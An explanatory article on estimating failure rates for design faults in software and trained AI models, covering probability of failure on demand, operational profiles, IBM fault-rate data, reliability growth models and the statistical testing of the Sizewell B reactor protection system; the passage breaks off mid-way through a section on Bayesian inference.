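# Failure rates for design faults in software and AI systems

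## What a failure rate means for a program that never wears out

In reliability engineering, a failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as one failure in 10,000 hours. Engineers developed the idea mainly for physical parts, such as bearings, which wear as they turn. Nobody can predict exactly when a particular bearing will seize, but someone who has run several hundred until they failed can estimate how many will fail in a year. A program doesn't wear out, so given the same input in the same state, it does the same thing every time, and any mistake in it was there when the programmers delivered it. A trained AI model whose weights no longer change is closer to a program than to a bearing. So it isn't obvious what "one failure in 10,000 hours" could mean for a program or a model.

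### Faults, failures and demands

A fault is a defect in a design, program or trained model that can cause a failure. A failure is an event in which the system does not deliver the required service. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure because nothing triggers it.

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), the general international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic equipment, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure is "deterministically associated with a certain cause" (IEC 61508, quoted in Schäbe, 2025, *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*), and it goes away only when somebody changes the design, the process, the operations or the documentation. Design faults produce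 systematic failures, which recur whenever the same triggering conditions recur. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) calls software "pure design", so all its failures are systematic and result from somebody's mistake in thinking. Hardware can have design faults too, and they account for a growing share of its failures as engineers get better at controlling physical decay.

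A demand is one occasion on which something calls on the system to act, together with all the input and state that affect the outcome. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, uses the term "input case" and defines it very broadly, including values left in memory by earlier programs, the load on the computer, the timing of each input and even a defective memory cell. If a control program reads two variables a hundred times each during a run, a single demand is a point in a 200-dimensional space.

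A demand is defined broadly, to include the program's state and surroundings as well as its input, because the same demand should always produce the same outcome as long as nobody alters the program. Software's determinism therefore depends partly on how demands are described. If a program fails on Monday and works on Tuesday with what looks like the same input, something in its state or surroundings differed that the description of the demand left out. This happens often. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that many software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on things like the activity of other programs in the same computer.

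### One program, two failure probabilities

The set of demands on which a system fails is its failure region. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands and conditions that the system meets in actual use. Put together, they give the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the probability that a demand drawn from the operational profile ends in failure. If p(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F is the failure region, then

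pfd = Σ p(x), summed over every demand x in F.

Each demand either belongs to F or does not, so all the probabilities in the formula come from how people use the system, not from chance inside the program.

In an invented example, a railway company installs the same ticket program at two stations. The program handles three kinds of demand, and a fault makes it fail on every group ticket.

| Kind of demand | Outcome | Share at a commuter station | Share at a museum station |
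|---|---|---|---|
| Single ticket | works | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Return ticket | works | 0.299 | 0.450 |
| Group ticket | fails | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| **pfd** | | **0.001** | **0.050** |

The two machines run the same code with the same fault, but one fails fifty times as often per ticket as the other. A passenger at the commuter station might reasonably call the machine there reliable. Littlewood points out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they can only mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that real operating systems are known to differ greatly in reliability from one site to another.

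The same fault can also differ in size from one station to another. Strigini and Littlewood define the "size" of a fault as the probability that a demand lands in its failure region, which is also the amount by which the pfd falls once a programmer successfully removes the fault. Repairing the group-ticket fault lowers the pfd by 0.001 at one station and by 0.050 at the other.

Real demands are too numerous to list, so analysts group them into classes. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, write the pfd of a whole system as a weighted average, Σ pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a demand belongs to class i and qᵢ is the probability of failure within that class. For the ticket machine, the three values of q are 0, 0 and 1. An analyst can put in the p values of a new site and keep the q values from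 the old one, assuming the mix of demands within each class stays the same. If the program had failed only on groups of more than twenty, q for group tickets would depend on how many of the groups were school parties, and the museum would probably have a higher q as well as a higher p.

### What an observer does not know

Strigini and Littlewood argue that probability still applies when the outcome of every demand is fixed, because an observer is uncertain both about which demands will arrive and about which demands trigger a failure.

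Even a technician who knows the group-ticket fault's exact failure region and its pfd of 0.001 cannot say when the machine at the commuter station will next fail, because she does not know when the next group will arrive. More testing would not help her, because the uncertainty comes from the passengers.

A second technician knows the share of each kind of ticket but not whether the program has a fault, so he does not know the pfd. In this simplified example, every demand of a kind behaves alike, so one successful single ticket and one successful return ticket show him that those kinds of demand work. The pfd must then be either 0 or 0.001. He can find out which by selling a group ticket, but not by selling another thousand single tickets. Testing reduces this kind of uncertainty only when it includes demands whose outcome is still unknown.

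In practice an assessor faces both at once, and the failure region is scattered through a space of demands too large to test exhaustively. The assessor also can't list the failing demands and avoid them. As Littlewood and Strigini remark, anyone who knew which untried inputs would fail could use that knowledge to fix the fault. A fix may not work or may introduce a new fault, and even a good one improves the pfd by an amount that nobody knows exactly.

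### "Random" and "systematic"

The standard vocabulary tends to obscure this. A 2013 ISO technical report on safety calculations, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's glossary entry *Random Failure*, calls random failures "the contrary of systematic failures" because systematic failures occur with probability 1 when certain conditions are met. A reader could easily conclude that probability applies to worn bearings but not to software.

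Littlewood considers the terminology very misleading. The word "systematic", he argues, describes the fault mechanism, the way a fault causes a failure once the right circumstances occur. That mechanism is deterministic, since a program that failed once on an input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. But the people who depend on a system care about the failure process, the series of failures they see over months of operation. That process is uncertain because nobody knows when the triggering circumstances will next occur. Software failures therefore need probabilistic measures just as hardware failures do.

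The ISO wording is compatible with this. If a failure is certain once its conditions are met, it is as probable as those conditions. At the commuter station, the conditions have probability 0.001 and the failure has probability 1 once they are met, so the pfd is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001.

Littlewood limits his claim, noting that the detailed models for software failures generally differ from those for hardware failures. Replacing a broken part restores a machine to its earlier reliability, whereas removing a design fault makes a program more reliable than it was before. A program can also resume work after a failure with the fault still in it, unlike a machine with a snapped shaft.

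Schäbe, who writes only about hardware, agrees that systematic failures occur at random times because their triggers do, but he thinks that probability cannot describe some of them at all. One of his examples is equipment that cannot withstand the high voltage of a railway traction system and fails as soon as it is exposed to it, whatever the laboratory figures were. This looks more like a drastic change of operational profile than a failure of probability, since a fatal condition that was absent from the laboratory becomes almost certain. His other example, a hacker, is harder to explain this way. An attacker looks for demands because they cause failure, so their frequency in ordinary use does not indicate how often they will occur in an attack.

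### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) suits systems that act only when needed. A reactor protection system, for example, has to act only when the plant leaves its safe limits. Littlewood gives the required pfd for the system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, as 10⁻³. For a system that runs continuously, such as aircraft flight controls, the natural measure is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure under a stated operational profile. Exposure is the amount of observed or predicted use, measured in demands, hours, miles or tasks.

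IEC 61508 uses both measures. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of dangerous failure probability for a safety function. For functions that rarely have to act, SIL 1 covers average probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

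Converting a pfd to an hourly rate requires knowing how often demands arrive. If the commuter station's machine sells 20 tickets an hour, a pfd of 0.001 means 0.02 failures an hour, or one in 50 hours. At a country halt with the same mix of tickets but one sale every ten hours, the same pfd means one failure in 10,000 hours. The hourly rate is lower at the halt only because the machine there sells fewer tickets, not because the program is better.

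Clock time can also mislead because a program cannot fail while it is not running. Strigini and Littlewood advise measuring time in a way that keeps the failure rate roughly constant, and for many programs processor time works better than calendar time.

IEC 61508 defines its "average probability of dangerous failure on demand" as mean unavailability, in effect the share of time during which the equipment cannot respond. Ladkin, in the 2017 chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, concludes that this is a different quantity from the pfd described above, despite the similar name. A program that restarts cleanly between widely spaced demands has zero unavailability but may still respond wrongly to some of them. His conclusion rests on a strict reading of "unavailability"; a note in the standard also counts failures caused by the demand itself. Anyone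 who finds a pfd in a safety document should check which quantity the writer meant.

### The Bernoulli and Poisson processes

To draw conclusions from a record of use, statisticians need a model of how failures follow one another. For separate demands, they usually use the Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two outcomes and a constant probability of failure, like repeated tosses of one coin.

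Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2017) explains how a deterministic program can fit this description. Imagine an urn containing one ball for each past run of the program. Each ball is labelled with the run's input and is white if the run succeeded or black if it failed. Someone stirs the urn, draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats the process. Each ball's colour is fixed, just as each input's outcome is, but the draws still form a Bernoulli process. In the long run, the proportion of black balls drawn settles near the proportion in the urn. An urn for the commuter station would hold one black ball in every thousand.

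Software execution can be treated as a Bernoulli process only under certain conditions, which Ladkin (2022) set out in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, in reply to two critics, Daniels and Tudor, who had called the method flawed. An assessor must define what counts as a trial, including its starting state, and each trial must have the same probability of failure whatever happened in earlier trials. Ladkin describes a simplified reactor emergency shutdown device that clears its whole memory after each shutdown command, so every trial starts in the same state. The second condition would not hold if the software kept a one-byte counter, which cannot go above 255, and nobody reset it. A trial that started with the counter at zero would run normally, but one that started at 255 would be certain to fail, so earlier trials would change the probability of failure in later ones.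 The outcomes must also be recorded correctly, because a failure that nobody notices is counted as a success.

The way a program is used can violate the conditions as easily as its code can. If the museum's school parties all come in June, the chance of failure is not constant over the year, and failures will bunch together even if the annual average is right. In flight control, each set of sensor readings closely resembles the one before it, so Strigini and Littlewood recommend treating a long stretch of operation as a single demand.

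The counterpart for continuous operation is the Poisson process, which has a constant failure rate, λ. What happens in one interval does not affect what happens in another. The probability of a failure in any very short interval is λ times the length of the interval, and the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). The two processes have similar mathematics, but an analyst cannot swap one for the other, because a Bernoulli process is a sequence of separate trials and a Poisson process runs in continuous time. Another chapter in Ladkin's book makes this distinction in its title, *No Non-Trivial Poisson Process is at the Same Time a Non-Trivial Bernoulli Process*.

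Under the Poisson model, a system with a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours has only about a 37% chance of getting through its first 10,000 hours without failure, so the figure is not a lifespan. If the system has already run for 9,000 hours without failing, its chance of failing in the next hour is the same as it was at the start. For a bearing, a constant failure rate is usually a simplification. Schäbe describes the typical failure rate of hardware as bathtub-shaped, high at first because of early failures, then level, then rising with age. Engineers who assume a constant rate have to weed out the weak parts beforehand and replace the rest before they wear. By contrast, the failure rate of an unaltered program stays constant for as long as its operational profile does, provided that nothing builds up in its memory from one run to the next.

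## IBM service records and the difference between counting faults and measuring failures

Software companies often judge a program by its number of faults per thousand lines of code. Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, put the usual number after delivery at between one and ten. This count indicates how often a program will fail only if all its faults are about equally likely to cause a failure. Edward Adams found, in a 1984 study in IBM's research journal, that some faults were far more likely to cause failures than others.

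Adams was interested in maintenance. IBM issued fixes for faults in programs that customers were already running, and each customer could install the fixes in advance or wait until a fault caused trouble. Installing them took work, and a fix could introduce a new fault. The benefit of a fix depended on how many problems the fault would otherwise have caused, so Adams needed to know how often each fault caused a failure.

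According to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, Adams studied design errors that customers reported from 1975 to 1980 in nine of IBM's most widely used products, including the operating system MVS and the database system IMS. Adams modelled each fault as causing problems at random in execution time, at its own characteristic rate, and estimated how each product's faults were distributed across eight rate classes. A fault in the highest-rate class caused a failure about once in 19 months of use, and one in the lowest-rate class about once in 60,000 months, or 5,000 years.

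Records covering a few years can contain such rare events because they pool many customers. A thousand installations running for five years each add up to 5,000 years of use, during which a fault in the slowest class would cause one failure on average.

*Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) averages Adams's percentages over the nine products and also gives the share of failures each class would cause.

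| Average time between failures caused by one fault (years of use) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of each product's faults were in the 5,000-year class, with the proportion ranging only from 31.2% to 34.3%. Adams estimated these percentages with a model, so some of the uniformity may come from the model rather than the products.

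The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. In Adams's figures, the rarest third of the faults causes less than 1% of the failures. Ladkin mistakenly concluded from these figures that statistical testing could find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures, because a third of the faults were too rare to turn up.

### Adding up the rates

The last column of the table follows from a simple additive model. Each fault has its own failure rate, which is the rate at which demands land in its failure region, and the failure rate of the whole program is the sum:

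λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N.

The sum is exact if no demand triggers two faults at once. If failure regions overlap, it counts some failures twice and overstates the rate.

If 100 faults are distributed as in the table, the 33.4 in the slowest class together cause about 0.007 failures a year (33.4/5,000). The 0.4 in the fastest class cause about 0.25 (0.4/1.58). All eight classes cause 0.84 failures a year, so the fastest class accounts for 30% of them.

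Suppose one team removes 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years. The program's failure rate falls by 100 × 1/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. A second team removes a single fault that causes a failure every five years, and the rate falls by 0.2. The second team has reduced the failure rate ten times as much, even though the first team removed 100 times as many faults.

Mills and colleagues concluded from Adams's data that a company could remove more than 60% of a product's errors and reduce its failure rate by less than 3%. They called error counts "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability. That goes a little too far, because if two newly released products have the same mix of fault rates, as Adams's nine nearly did, the one with twice as many faults will fail about twice as often. The count loses its value once programmers start fixing faults, because users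 mostly meet the high-rate faults first, and removing those changes the mix.

The rates are averages over many customers, so a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of average use may appear every month at a site that relies on an unusual feature.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of high-rate defects found early in a product's life. Once a program had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to deal with most newly found defects only when they caused trouble. The risk of bad fixes was one reason to wait. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix earlier failures, but in his own summary Adams says only that fixes can cause additional problems.

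### Reliability growth models

During testing, programmers usually fix faults as testers find them, so the failure rate keeps changing. A reliability growth model describes that change statistically. It uses the times between successive failures to estimate the current failure rate and forecast how the rate will fall with further testing. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) divides software reliability models into seven broad categories.

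Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest growth models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each has the same failure rate φ, and that every failure leads immediately to a perfect fix. The program's failure rate is therefore Nφ at the start and (N − k)φ after k fixes. With ten faults and a φ of 0.01 per hour, the average wait for the next failure is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours when five faults remain, and 100 hours when one remains. The analyst estimates N and φ by finding the values that make the observed waits most probable.

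*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) illustrates a similar model with a system that failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time. The model estimated that there would be 105 failures in total and that the failure rate had dropped from about 13 an hour to about 0.85, with a 95% upper limit of 1.47. The model treats faults as equal, so with seven of the 105 failures (a fifteenth) still to come, the rate had fallen to roughly a fifteenth of its starting value.

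Adams's records and a laboratory experiment reported in *Software reliability* both contradict the assumption that faults have equal failure rates. The experimenters ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rates of individual errors. They found that the rates varied widely enough to invalidate many of the models then in use. The logarithm of the software's failure rate fell almost linearly with each correction, so each correction reduced the rate by about the same proportion, not by the same amount.

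Littlewood and Verrall had already proposed a model in 1973 that did not assume that all faults cause failures at the same rate or that every fix is perfect. They treated the failure rate after each fix as uncertain and gave it a probability distribution. This distribution shifts towards lower rates as fixes accumulate, although any particular fix may make the program worse.

Models of this kind can work well for short-term predictions. Littlewood notes that no single model is accurate for every program, but an analyst can run several on the same failure data, compare their earlier predictions with what happened next, and learn which to trust.

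Estimates of failure rates far below those observed can depend on the choice of model. Musa and Ackerman describe a second model, in which each successive correction reduces the failure rate by less. Suppose an analyst fits both of their models to the two ends of the original record, 13 failures an hour at the start and 0.85 after 11 hours. If testing and fixing continue to 110 hours, the equal-faults model gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ failures an hour, while the other gives about 0.09. The first rate would satisfy an aircraft regulator, but the second means a failure about every 11 hours.

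In practice, reliability tends to follow the less optimistic kind of curve. Littlewood analysed the testing of a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of execution to 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds. Testers had to run the program nearly twelve times as long to make it less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up early, while the rest take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less.

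Littlewood's more serious objection, for safety systems, is that a growth model averages over the good and bad fixes in the record, but the user receives the program as the last fix left it. That fix may have introduced a fault of any size, and the earlier failures provide no evidence about it. Littlewood's cautious alternative is to treat the program as new after each fix and count only the failure-free running since then.

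### Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield work out the highest failure rate a program could have after a given amount of use, rather than extrapolating a trend. They assume the number of faults in the program at the start is known.

They assume that each fault has a constant failure rate, which requires a stable operational profile, that removing one fault does not change the rates of the others, and that whenever a fault causes a failure, somebody detects and corrects the fault immediately.

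Consider one fault with rate λ. Under the Poisson model, it survives T hours of use without causing a failure with probability e^(−λT). If it survives, it adds λ to the program's failure rate, and if not, it adds nothing because somebody has removed it. Its expected contribution after T hours is therefore

λe^(−λT).

A fault with a high rate contributes little because it has almost certainly gone. A fault with a very low rate has probably survived but contributes little anyway. The worst fault lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

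(1 − λT)e^(−λT) = 0, so λ = 1/T.

The worst fault is thus one that would show up once in T hours on average, and its expected contribution is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so N faults together contribute at most

N/(eT).

For 100 initial faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0037 failures an hour, which is one failure in roughly 270 hours. A fault that causes a failure every 100 hours on average has practically no chance of lasting that long. A fault that causes a failure every million hours has a 99% chance of surviving but adds only a millionth of a failure per hour. The program reaches the limit only if all 100 faults have a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours.

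The bound N/(eT) applies to the expected failure rate. In a particular program each fault has either been removed or remains, so the actual rate may be higher, and the formula gives no confidence level. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extended the theory to the probability that a program runs for a further period without failing.

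The limit overstates the failure rate by an amount that depends on how widely the faults' rates are spread. Bishop and Bloomfield estimate that if the faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit will be about four times the actual rate. With Adams's proportions, the gap can be much wider early on. A hundred faults in those proportions cause 0.84 failures a year at release, while the limit after 10,000 hours, a little over a year, is 32 a year. After 100 years of use, pooled over many copies that all receive the fixes, the limit is 0.37 a year and the expected rate is about 0.10. The formula is informative only once T is long enough for a good part of the faults to have had a chance to appear.

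Real projects break all three assumptions, but Bishop and Bloomfield argue that the effect is often temporary. When users switch to a new mode of operation, they meet faults that earlier use could not have exposed, and the failure rate jumps. The limit applies again once use has covered all the modes. A bad fix adds a fault that has been exposed to use only since the fix, but after much more use, the most it can add to the failure rate is close to that of the fault it replaced. Poor diagnosis has a lasting effect, because if programmers need d failures to track down each fault, the limit rises to Nd/(eT).

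Bishop and Bloomfield compared the formula with several sets of data. One set came from three programs, with 31 faults between them, that an experimental project had written to the same specification and tested on a stable distribution of inputs. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the formula's limit, but one was far shorter because a correction had introduced a new fault. In the records of Tropico-R, a Brazilian telephone exchange system, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the limit. It was also sometimes low after long use, which Bishop and Bloomfield connect with the installation of new exchanges.

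These were not true forecasts, because the number of faults came from the same records. The calculation for the experiment used the number found, and those for the industrial systems added 50% to the known faults. Someone applying the formula at release would have to estimate N, the number of faults, from something like the length of the code, and an estimate half the true number would halve the limit.

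More information about the faults can tighten the limit. Bishop and Bloomfield used a measured initial failure rate and an assumed family of rate distributions to predict Tropico-R's improvement from about one failure a day to about one a year. Their prediction was accurate to within a factor of three. A later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, uses evidence that the logarithms of fault rates follow a bell curve to derive a less pessimistic limit.

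### Musa's procedure for building an operational profile

All these calculations assume that the program's use during testing resembles its later use, so they require an estimate of that later use. In 1993 John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a five-step procedure for making such an estimate, called an operational profile.

The analyst first groups the customers, the organisations that acquire the system, by how they are likely to use it. Within each group, the analyst identifies groups of users, who may be people or other machines. The third step is to list the system modes, such as normal service and maintenance, because the same user may do different things in each. The analyst then lists the functions, which are the tasks as a user would describe them. Finally, the analyst breaks the functions into operations, which are the tasks as the finished program carries them out, and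 which testers can run. At each step, the analyst estimates the share of use that falls to each group, mode, function or operation.

Suppose the supplier of the ticket program from the previous section sells it to commuter railways, which account for 80% of all use, and to tourist railways, which account for 20%. The table shows the five steps for three operations. Each figure is a share of the use in the row above it.

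| Step | Return ticket, tourist railway | Group ticket, tourist railway | Group ticket, commuter railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers: type of railway | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Users: passengers rather than staff | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| System mode: connected to the network | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Function: type of ticket | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Operation: payment by card | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
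| **Share of all use** | **0.0616** | **0.0068** | **0.0005** |
| **Tests out of 10,000** | **616** | **68** | **5** |

The share of all use is the product of the five figures above it, and the testers divide their tests in the same proportions. The figures may come from sales records, logs of an older system or interviews. Musa and Ackerman say that finding them can require special studies of existing systems, but that asking customers how they will use a program helps early on by clarifying what it has to do.

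Cobb and Mills recommend describing use as a Markov process, a set of states with a probability for each move from one to the next. For the ticket machine, the states might be "choosing a ticket", "paying" and "printing". A test is then a random walk through the states, and it covers sequences such as cancelling a payment and starting again, which a list of separate operations would miss.

### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate a rate

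Musa and Ackerman distinguish system testing that checks whether a program is good enough to release from system testing that improves it by finding and removing faults. To measure a failure rate, testers choose cases in proportion to the operational profile, record the execution time between failures, and continue until the model gives the required rate at the required level of confidence. A tester who wants to find faults has no reason to keep to those proportions, and will try inputs she suspects the programmers forgot, such as empty fields, impossible dates and a party of 999.

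Her results do not give the failure rate in use. If she sells 100 group tickets and all of them fail, she has found a serious fault, but the 100% failure rate in her tests is far higher than the 0.001 probability of failure at the commuter station. Similarly, an AI system's failure rate on a benchmark of deliberately difficult questions does not give its failure rate in use.

Cobb and Mills argue that usage testing, or testing in proportion to use, is also the better way to improve a program. They compare it with coverage testing, in which testers try to exercise every path through the code, and they assume that coverage testing is as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does. Adams's figures then imply that coverage testers would devote 61.6% of their effort to faults that cause 2.9% of the failures, and only 1.4% to faults that cause 53.7%. Cobb and Mills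 calculate that usage testing is 21 times as effective per fix. But their calculation gives the average failure rate of the next fault a usage tester finds, which is about 21 failures per thousand months. The average for a coverage tester is 0.70, so the ratio should be about 30.

Both figures depend on the assumption about coverage testing, which Cobb and Mills state but do not test. The advantage also shrinks with each fix, because usage testers remove the most frequent faults first and the rare ones remain. Ten years of representative use has only a 0.2% chance of exposing a particular 5,000-year fault, whereas a tester who guesses the right conditions can expose it in an afternoon.

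A failure's frequency is also different from its severity. Testers who test each operation in proportion to its use will spend little time on one that is rare but dangerous when it goes wrong. Musa and Ackerman suggest grouping failures by severity so that an analyst can set a stricter target for the dangerous ones.

Some practical methods depart from the operational profile and then correct for the difference. Musa and Ackerman describe "testing compression", in which testers leave out repetitions that are unlikely to reveal anything new. In their example the compression factor is two, so the expected failure rate in service is half the rate measured in testing.

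The weighted average from the previous section allows a similar correction for rare operations. Testers can sell 500 group tickets in the commuter railway's configuration instead of 5, estimate that operation's probability of failure, and multiply it by 0.0005 when they add up the total. The 500 sales must still resemble the group tickets that passengers buy, and the weight of 0.0005 must be accurate.

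## The Sizewell B reactor protection system and the arithmetic of failure-free tests

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast of England, has a computer-based system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Engineers tested it with thousands of simulated emergencies, choosing each kind in proportion to how often they expected it to occur, and used the results to put an upper limit on the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd). The same arithmetic applies to any program or model that passes every test in a long, representative series.

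### The primary and secondary protection systems

The primary protection system is computer-based. *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*, a set of slides by Wilson, shows four parallel channels, or guardlines, whose outputs go to a vote. The software has about 100,000 lines of code. The site's press officer told Virus Bulletin (1993) that the software is stored in permanent memory chips, so operators can adjust calibrations but cannot add code. Any design faults therefore remain until engineers replace the program.

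A hard-wired secondary system that uses no computers backs up the primary one. In a parliamentary answer printed in Hansard (1989), a minister said that the primary system would protect against all faults in the plant, and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults".

This division follows from how often each kind of fault occurs. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, regulators typically want all releases of radioactivity to total fewer than about one in a million years. A common fault, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against it must fail no more than about once in 10 million demands. Welbourne thinks nobody can justify such a figure for one system, but two sufficiently different systems with pfds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ would reach it. For an accident expected once in 10,000 years, a single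 system with a pfd of 10⁻³ is enough.

Multiplying the two pfds assumes that the systems fail independently. Littlewood warns that separately written programs do not, partly because some demands are hard for any designer to handle. He suggests a safer calculation for a simple hard-wired backup. An assessor estimates the probability that the backup has any design fault, say 10⁻², and assumes that a faulty backup fails whenever the primary does. If the presence of a fault is independent of the primary's failures, the combined pfd is at most the primary's pfd of 10⁻³ multiplied by 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵.

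According to The Independent, the British Computer Society thought the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate saw no new safety issues in the society's letter, according to Hansard (1993).

The inspectorate had already demanded a great deal of evidence, including code analysis and tests with randomly generated plant conditions. Welbourne puts the effort at 250 person-years. Littlewood reports that the experts still agreed that the evidence did not support the original requirement, a pfd of 10⁻⁴. They accepted 10⁻³, and a review of the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was good enough. The figure was a matter of judgement at that stage, because the tests before licensing were not statistically representative of operational demands, and representative tests came later.

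### Sampling emergencies

The testers needed a computer model of the plant because they could not wait for a reactor to produce thousands of real emergencies. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that the test inputs such a model generates must follow the operational profile, not just be inputs the plant could have produced.

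*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes what this involves. Analysts list the events that could call on the protection system, such as a loss of coolant, a pump failure or a control rod failure, and estimate how often each happens. For each event, they work out the transient, or how temperatures, pressures, flows and neutron flux change over the following seconds or minutes. Testers then feed the simulated signals into the protection system and check whether it trips (shuts down) the reactor. Every simulated emergency should end in a trip, so the oracle, the procedure for deciding whether an outcome counts as a failure, is simple.

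The same kind of event can produce different transients, so testers also vary the details of each event. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how the energy company EDF tested a new controller for a steam pressure valve. The plant model varied the volume of the steam mains, the starting pressure and the way the pressure rose and fell. The oracle compared the new controller with the obsolete one and with a model controller. These tests exposed a mistake in the new controller's configuration.

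Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the Sizewell B system was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a pfd of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. Littlewood's account seems to describe a larger test, of about 46,000 demands, which would have supported a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The smaller number fits better with *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022), which says that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met the 10⁻³ requirement.

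### How many demands are enough

Suppose a system has a pfd of p and testers run n independent demands. The probability that a single demand succeeds is 1 − p, so the probability that they all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So n is roughly 3/p, and the bound after n clean demands is roughly 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The table gives the number of clean demands needed, rounded up.

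| Required pfd | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes a little over twice as many demands, while lowering the pfd tenfold takes ten times as many. If one-minute tests run continuously, 4,603 demands take just over three days. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997) quotes a Finnish requirement that the pfd for reactor shutdown be below 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 demands, or seven months at the same rate. Far lower targets, such as those for flight control software, would take too long to demonstrate by testing.

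The rule also provides a quick check on other claims. Welbourne reports that the two computer-based shutdown systems at Darlington in Canada each carried a claimed pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and that testing demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips on randomly generated transients. Even if those transients were representative, 10,000 failure-free demands support a pfd of only 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, so the claim had to rest partly on other evidence.

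### What "95% confidence" means

The calculation behind "95% confidence in a pfd below 0.001" assumes a value for the pfd and gives the probability of the test result at that value. It does not give the probability that this system's pfd is below 0.001, though the 95% is easily mistaken for that.

Suppose a supplier submits a large number of programs, each with a pfd of 0.0011, slightly worse than the requirement. About 3.7% of them will get through 2,995 demands without a failure. The supplier can then claim 95% confidence that each of these meets the requirement, although none of them does. The procedure guarantees only that a program with a pfd of 0.001 or worse has at most a 5% chance of passing. How many of the passing programs meet the requirement depends on how many of the submitted programs did.

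Good programs also often fail the test. One with a pfd of 0.0005, twice as good as required, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without failing. Even a program ten times better than required fails the test about a quarter of the time. A supplier who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a program much better than the target.

The 5% covers only bad luck in the draw of demands, not a poor plant model, a wrong estimate of how often pumps fail, or an oracle that misses failures.

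### Predicting the next demands

Bayesian inference does give a probability for the particular system under test, but it needs a prior, the probability distribution held over the pfd before the test results. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean demands, the updated distribution has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that the pfd is no greater than p is

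1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹.

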